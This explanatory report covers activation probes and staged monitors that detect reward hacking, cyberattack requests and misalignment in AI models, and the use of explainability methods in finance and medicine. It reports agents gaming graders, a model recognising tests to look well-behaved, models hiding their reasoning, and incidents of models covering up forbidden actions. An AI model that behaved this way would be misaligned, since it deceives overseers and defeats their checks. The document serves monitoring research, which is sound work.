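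Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes did better on an autoencoder's internal features than on raw activations, and recommends using those features when computation is limited. When more computation is available, it recommends prompting the model with the monitoring task and probing the resulting activations, which needs fewer training examples. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell described detection tasks where autoencoders did worse than probes on raw activations. They also discussed a production system at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that finds personal data in text in several languages.

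### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaming a task's score instead of doing the task. A coding agent might look for the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading software. Developers want to catch this during training, because a model that gets a high score for cheating learns to cheat more.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. The team found it by applying difference-in-means to simple artificial examples of code. This method separately averages the activations on examples with a property and on examples without it, then subtracts one average from the other.

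Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1) on cheating examples and (1, 2) on honest ones. The probe's weights are the difference, (2, −1). The cheating average then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the honest average scores 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new activation of (4, 1) scores 7 and triggers the alarm, while (1, 3) scores −1 and doesn't. Finding the weights takes only averages and a subtraction, so most of the computation is running the model on the examples.

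Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates reflect a broad definition. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do either of the last two and still solve the task honestly.

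Goodfire reports that the probes worked well outside their training data and caught cases that language model judges missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. A judge can only assess what the agent wrote, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it added 36 and 59. A judge may also catch cases that a probe misses, so this result doesn't make judges redundant.

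Probes are also useful when there are too many transcripts for people to read. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million. If a probe ran on every attempt, developers could pause a training run while an agent is cheating. Impossible or badly graded tasks encourage cheating, so developers could also look for tasks that trigger the probe unusually often and fix them before training continues.

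### False alarms when bad sessions are rare

Goodfire followed this research with a monitoring product. In October 2026, it reported results for detecting malicious sessions on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The probes cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and about $200,000 for external monitors, and added less than 2% to response time. They caught 93% of malicious sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones.

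The probes are therefore about 29 times cheaper than the less expensive external monitor and about 1,100 times cheaper than the other. This saving is much smaller than the reduction in multiplications, presumably because a live service has other costs, such as moving activations between machines and storing the scores.

A false alarm rate of 5.5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common malicious sessions are. If a share p of sessions is malicious, the share of flagged sessions that are really malicious is

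0.93p / [0.93p + 0.055(1 − p)].

For a million sessions, this gives:

| Malicious sessions | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.17% |

The first row resembles a training run in which half of all attempts involve cheating. Almost every alarm is correct, so developers could act on the probe alone. Public services are probably closer to the last two rows. If one session in 1,000 is malicious, about 59 of every 60 alarms are false. For every million sessions, a company that blocked all flagged sessions would block 930 malicious ones and nearly 55,000 legitimate ones. Having people review each flagged session for three minutes instead would take about 2,800 hours.

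Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malicious sessions. A second stage of review avoids much of this trade-off. The probe checks everything, and a slower, more accurate monitor checks only the flagged sessions, which are 5.6% of the total in the third row. If flagged sessions are about as long as the others, using the $5,420 monitor as the second stage costs about $300 per million exchanges. Adding the cost of the probes brings the total to about $490, less than a tenth of the cost of running that monitor on everything. If the $200,000 monitor is used instead, the total is about $11,400.

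Suppose the second monitor clears 98% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the malicious sessions it receives. People would then have about 2,000 sessions to review instead of 56,000, and nearly half would be malicious. However, the second stage can't recover the 70 malicious sessions that the probe missed, and it would wrongly clear about 46 more, lowering the overall detection rate from 93% to 88%. Developers therefore usually want a first stage that misses very little, even if it raises many false alarms.

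### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published a much more detailed evaluation, in which Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from a middle layer of the model. The task is difficult because attackers and security staff ask similar questions. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, almost all of them short single requests, then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt.

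Linear probes that average over all tokens failed badly on long prompts. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores 6, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 100-token prompt with 30 harmful tokens, the average is 1.1, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same 30 tokens appear alongside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

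Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score. One probe of this type missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that calculates a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights that favour the most relevant ones, and takes the highest of those averages. This makes a single odd token less likely to get a prompt flagged.

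The table compares this design with other probes and with language models prompted to classify the same requests. An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but over the whole prompt. The weighted error covers all of the team's tests, including some not in the table, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
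|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. At 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes, so a full training set doesn't fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts.

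It also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Overall, it was more accurate than Flash Lite and slightly less accurate than Flash, although these comparisons are very uncertain.

Simpler probes do better when the prompts in deployment resemble their training data. Kramár and colleagues measured how often a probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one on 12 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics and news. The median was 94% for a linear classifier and about 98% for the best designs. A team with short, predictable inputs may therefore gain little from a more complex probe.

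Designing a better probe can take a lot of human work, so the team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from the attention probe. One had a weighted error of 2.5%, about the same as the selected probe's. People still had to build the scoring system and correct it when AlphaEvolve exploited its flaws, a problem known as reward hacking.

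### Combining a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score, unlike in the simple two-stage system described above. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a language model.

Their software chooses the thresholds using a set of labelled examples. It first sends every prompt to the language model, then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, starting where this adds the least error per language model call saved. Reassigning prompts can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

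Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The team says this approach can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the larger saving must come from sending shorter prompts or fewer of them.

Google has put probes based on this work into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic has developed a similar system, in which a probe screens exchanges first and a language model examines the doubtful ones. According to the research newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, Anthropic's probes, which check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, read every layer and consider both the user's prompt and the model's answer, while Google's read one layer and only the prompt, so they can't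 detect a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

OpenAI uses probes to watch its own models for misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic so that people can intervene before an incident gets worse. Activation probes are the first layer, called "Layer 0". A model then reviews cases, an AI agent investigates them, and a further layer of automated investigation follows before humans respond. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post about the system, the probes check every token the model generates and pass concerning signals on for deeper investigation.

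Staged systems also use language models for the work they do best. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes one Gemini probe researcher's view that people who need to classify something should usually use a language model. A language model can follow a new written instruction straight away and give reasons for its decision, while a probe needs labelled examples and returns only a score. For a few thousand documents, the saving in computation is unlikely to justify the work of building a probe. The saving matters much more for a service that checks billions of tokens a day.

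### Whether the probe detects the right thing

A probe may respond to something that is only correlated with the property it is meant to detect. For example, if most cyberattack requests in its training data mention passwords, it could learn to detect mentions of passwords instead of cyberattack requests.

The way researchers collect examples can make a detector more likely to learn something other than what it is meant to detect. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one version of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on general instructions. It then uses activations from both to build a detector that runs while the model writes. The two sets of training data differ in subject and style as well as honesty, so the detector could learn to recognise any of those differences.

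One test for this uses "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. In the Gemini work, these included questions about how past security breaches happened and requests to check code for weaknesses. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The subject of a prompt affects the probe, but it still doesn't flag most harmless security questions. Flash flagged 14% of the same prompts, so reading the text with a language model doesn't avoid the problem.

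Goodfire also looked at which passages of internet text activated its reward-hacking direction most strongly. One describes computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another is about an AI system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage resembles the simple code examples used to find the direction, which is good evidence that the direction represents a general concept of gaming a measure.

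But both passages are about cheating, and the model reading them wasn't cheating. The direction may therefore also respond when an honest agent reads about reward hacking or warns a user against it. Suitable hard negatives would be honest attempts in which the agent discusses how someone could game the task's score.

Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model is using it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpretability, gives the example of a probe that classifies "This movie was terrible" as negative with 98% confidence. The layer therefore contains information about sentiment, but the model might ignore it when choosing its next word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

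A company needs that kind of evidence to explain why its model cheated, but not to catch cheating, as long as the signal still accompanies cheating in the conversations the probe will monitor. Test sets may not resemble those conversations closely enough to show whether it does. OpenAI says its checks include audits of current internal traffic as well as tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. To find out what a probe misses, such an audit has to include sessions the probe didn't flag, since those sessions may never reach the later layers of review.

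## Use in banks, hospitals, AI companies and universities

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said which of their models they check with probes or natural language autoencoders. Banks and hospitals publish far less about how they explain their models, so the evidence about them comes mainly from surveys, legal duties and announcements. Surveys rely on firms' own accounts of what they do, and legal duties don't show whether firms comply.

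### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth survey of the sector with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report from 13 November, gives some of the results. About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

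With about 100 answers, 24% is roughly two dozen firms. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true figure could be between about 16% and 32%. The firms also assessed themselves, and they may not know how much they don't understand.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms already used AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part and that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. That figure covers AI in general, while the 24% covers systems from outside suppliers, so comparing them doesn't show whether understanding has improved or worsened.

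Neither figure measures how many firms run explanation methods, because a firm can produce SHAP charts every day without understanding its model. But dependence on suppliers limits which methods a firm can use. A bank that can only send queries to a supplier's model can use only methods such as KernelSHAP, unless the supplier agrees to run other methods.

British supervisors have so far relied on general principles for managing models. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held discussions with firms in late 2025. The firms broadly supported this approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. Separate sessions with chief risk officers covered how to apply the principles, including to explainability.

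In October 2026, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) added examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. The Bank of England has listed explainability among the subjects its AI Consortium, a forum of public and private organisations, is working on. This is a plan for further work and doesn't specify how accurate a bank's explanations must be.

Some banks are looking beyond attributions of input features. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI through its internal workings. The podcast is evidence that people at a large bank are developing such methods, but not that Barclays runs one on live decisions, so the method counts as research use.

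### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have the clearest legal reason to explain individual outputs. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

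The commentary doesn't prescribe one way of choosing the reasons. For a scoring system, it accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants. The two can produce different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
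|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Repayment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 9 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant's main problem is income. Compared with everyone, it is repayment history, and income comes last.

For a scorecard that only adds up points, each shortfall is an interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed. The two permitted methods correspond to two choices of background dataset, or comparison group. A lender that moves from a scorecard to boosted trees can therefore keep the same comparison group and compute the values with TreeSHAP or WOODELF. The lender still has to decide which group to use, even with more accurate software.

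European law has different requirements. A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

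Shapley values don't provide counterfactual explanations, which describe how an applicant's data would have to differ for the lender's decision to change. To find one, a lender would have to change an entry such as income and run the model again. This usually takes few model calls, but finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision can take many more.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

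The duty to explain a decision under Article 86 falls on the bank that uses a credit model, even if it bought the model from another company. A bank that relies on its supplier's assurances may therefore need more information to explain decisions it did not fully understand when it made them. Article 86 does not require Shapley values or any other particular method. A bank could accurately calculate how much each input contributed to a score and still not explain how its staff used that score.

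The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The right doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would start to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for Annex III systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. That would make it harder to say which decisions Article 86 covers in the meantime.

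### Hospitals and driverless cars

A doctor can use an explanation to decide whether to trust a model's output, which is a harder test of the explanation than giving an applicant reasons. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on.

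Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points without explanations and about 4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points. Adding explanations recovered about 2 of those points, which could have been due to chance. The explanations were supposed to show when the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a patient's age or weight, but clinicians mostly failed to use them that way.

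This matches the fraud-review study at Feedzai and has the same limitation, since clinicians who used the model every day might learn to recognise its mistakes. A hospital buying such a system would still need to test its own doctors with and without the explanations, because a convincing image of the relevant part of an X-ray doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

Driverless cars leave much less time for explanation. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reports that researchers at the driverless-car company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have built a system that lets cars explain their decisions in real time. The system is a technical advance, but its existence does not mean it is in routine use on the road.

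Speed also makes it harder to check whether an explanation is faithful. If a car's explanation for braking is that a pedestrian was ahead, engineers need to know whether the pedestrian caused the braking or the explanation only describes the scene plausibly. They can test this in simulation by removing the pedestrian and seeing whether the car still brakes. This takes extra runs, which engineers can do after a journey if there isn't time during it.

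### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

AI companies can choose from more methods because they can read their own models' parameters and activations. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress towards solving it, and start with the simplest method that might work.

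When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

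Finding that vector took one pair of prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders, which take far more computation to train, did no better. The researchers also needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model, which is one reason Nanda and colleagues think people can use interpretability for safety without first explaining everything inside a model.

The researchers had themselves spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more by trying to use the features. They had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Using the features to make a model forget something gave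 similarly poor results.

Sparse autoencoders helped when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described them as good for generating unexpected hypotheses but worse than steering vectors and linear probes for detecting or changing a known concept. A team that already has a concept in mind can therefore usually avoid the expense of a sparse autoencoder.

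In the post, Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment. They do not call for it to stop, but they want to judge it by what people can do with the results.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In the 3 December 2026 post about the team's move away from decomposing whole models, Lindsey says the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main aims are to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

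One reason is that a simpler form of monitoring may be becoming less effective. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, which requires no access to its activations. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, probes and natural language autoencoders become more valuable, even if they get no cheaper.

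Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems outside the company and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation prompted the action. Hours of computing and human work may be acceptable for investigating a single serious incident, but the same method would be impractical for checking every conversation.

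The two teams have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering, while Anthropic's researchers put more weight in their post on the growing need for interpretability in safety work. Neither explanation depends on computing having become too expensive, although both changes favour methods that use less computing.

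### Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI also announced agreements with the outside organisations Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will work within OpenAI and use the company's own platform to analyse the internal workings of models. Their main tasks are monitoring training runs, finding faults and improving alignment.

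OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That description is fair, because Goodfire's first job is to help the company it is assessing. The findings may still be right, but outsiders will need to see the methods and evidence to judge them.

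How much access outside evaluators get is also in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give them the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

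With a series of saved versions of a model, an outside team can run probes and follow how a behaviour developed, which it can't do if it can only query the finished model. Full employee access would matter more for questions nobody had thought to include in the agreement, because assessors could look for evidence outside its scope.

METR's part of the programme includes looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Any company that relies on probes as a first layer of monitoring needs this kind of check.

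OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to the company several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition. The price suggests that OpenAI saw considerable value in the technology, but the agreement so far only describes planned work. Evidence of results will have to come from what Goodfire and OpenAI publish.

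### Universities

University researchers have helped to develop many of the methods in this field, and they use them mostly to study models. Those without access to a commercial model's parameters can still study open models, as the work on Llama, Gemma and Qwen shows. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, such research has become more informative because researchers can now train an open model to recognise tests or pursue a hidden goal, then check whether an interpretability method detects what they trained into it.

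As in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers know the answer in advance, so they can compare an expensive method with a simple one. However, a goal that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed.

Nanda and colleagues want researchers in universities as well as companies to work this way. For curiosity-driven projects, they recommend setting a time limit (they usually use two weeks) and then finding a task that would show whether the result is true and useful.

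The strongest disagreement with them is about basic science. One commenter on the post argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Someone choosing only projects likely to pay off within ten years might have rejected their work. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from smaller improvements.

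The two positions suit different institutions. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs a method that works now, and it can measure whether a probe catches more misbehaviour than a language model. A university can study whether neurons or dictionaries describe a model better, even if the answer has no immediate use. If university researchers all adopted the companies' priorities, fewer people would work on that question.

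### Whether cost is the main barrier

The cost of computing is rarely the main barrier to explaining credit decisions based on ordinary loan data. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, explaining all of them with TreeSHAP would take just over two hours, based on the 0.08 seconds per explanation that Lundberg and colleagues reported for a large tree model.

KernelSHAP takes far longer but may still be affordable. In the earlier example of a model with 30 features and 100 background cases, one explanation took 20 minutes. Explaining 100,000 refusals would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years, on one processor. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per processor-hour, that would cost about $1,700, or less than 2 cents per refusal. The lender can spread the work over many processors, and Regulation B generally allows 30 days to notify an applicant.

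Explanations cost much more for language models. A ProxySPEX explanation of the 80-sentence prompt uses about a million input tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a service that explained a million answers a day would pay about $1 million a day. That cost rules out routine use and pushes developers towards explaining a small sample of answers or using a method such as ContextCite.

Developers can also decide against an explainable design because it costs too much. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had made some progress on models built to be interpretable, but they saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for tabular data, such as loan records, where simple models cost little to build.

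Lack of understanding looks like a more serious obstacle for banks. In the 2026 survey, about three-quarters of firms did not say they understood their outside systems in depth. A faster version of KernelSHAP would make feature scores cheaper for those firms to compute, but they would still have to judge whether the background dataset was suitable and decide what to do when two features had similar scores. If a supplier refuses access to a model's parameters, a bank can't get around that by paying more, except by choosing another supplier.

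American legal standards let lenders choose between comparison groups that give different reasons for a decision, while the European ruling suggests that an explanation should show how different data would have changed the result. A lender that can satisfy its regulator with a simple method has little reason to pay for a more faithful one. More specific rules might change that, but a rule that required one method could keep lenders using it after a better one appeared.

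Doubts about whether explanations help are harder to overcome than any of these, because they apply even when the explanation is free. Explanations did not reliably improve decisions in either the respiratory-failure study or the Feedzai study. An organisation that gets the same result with its own staff would do better to spend the money on a more accurate model or on training staff to recognise the model's errors, unless the law requires an explanation.
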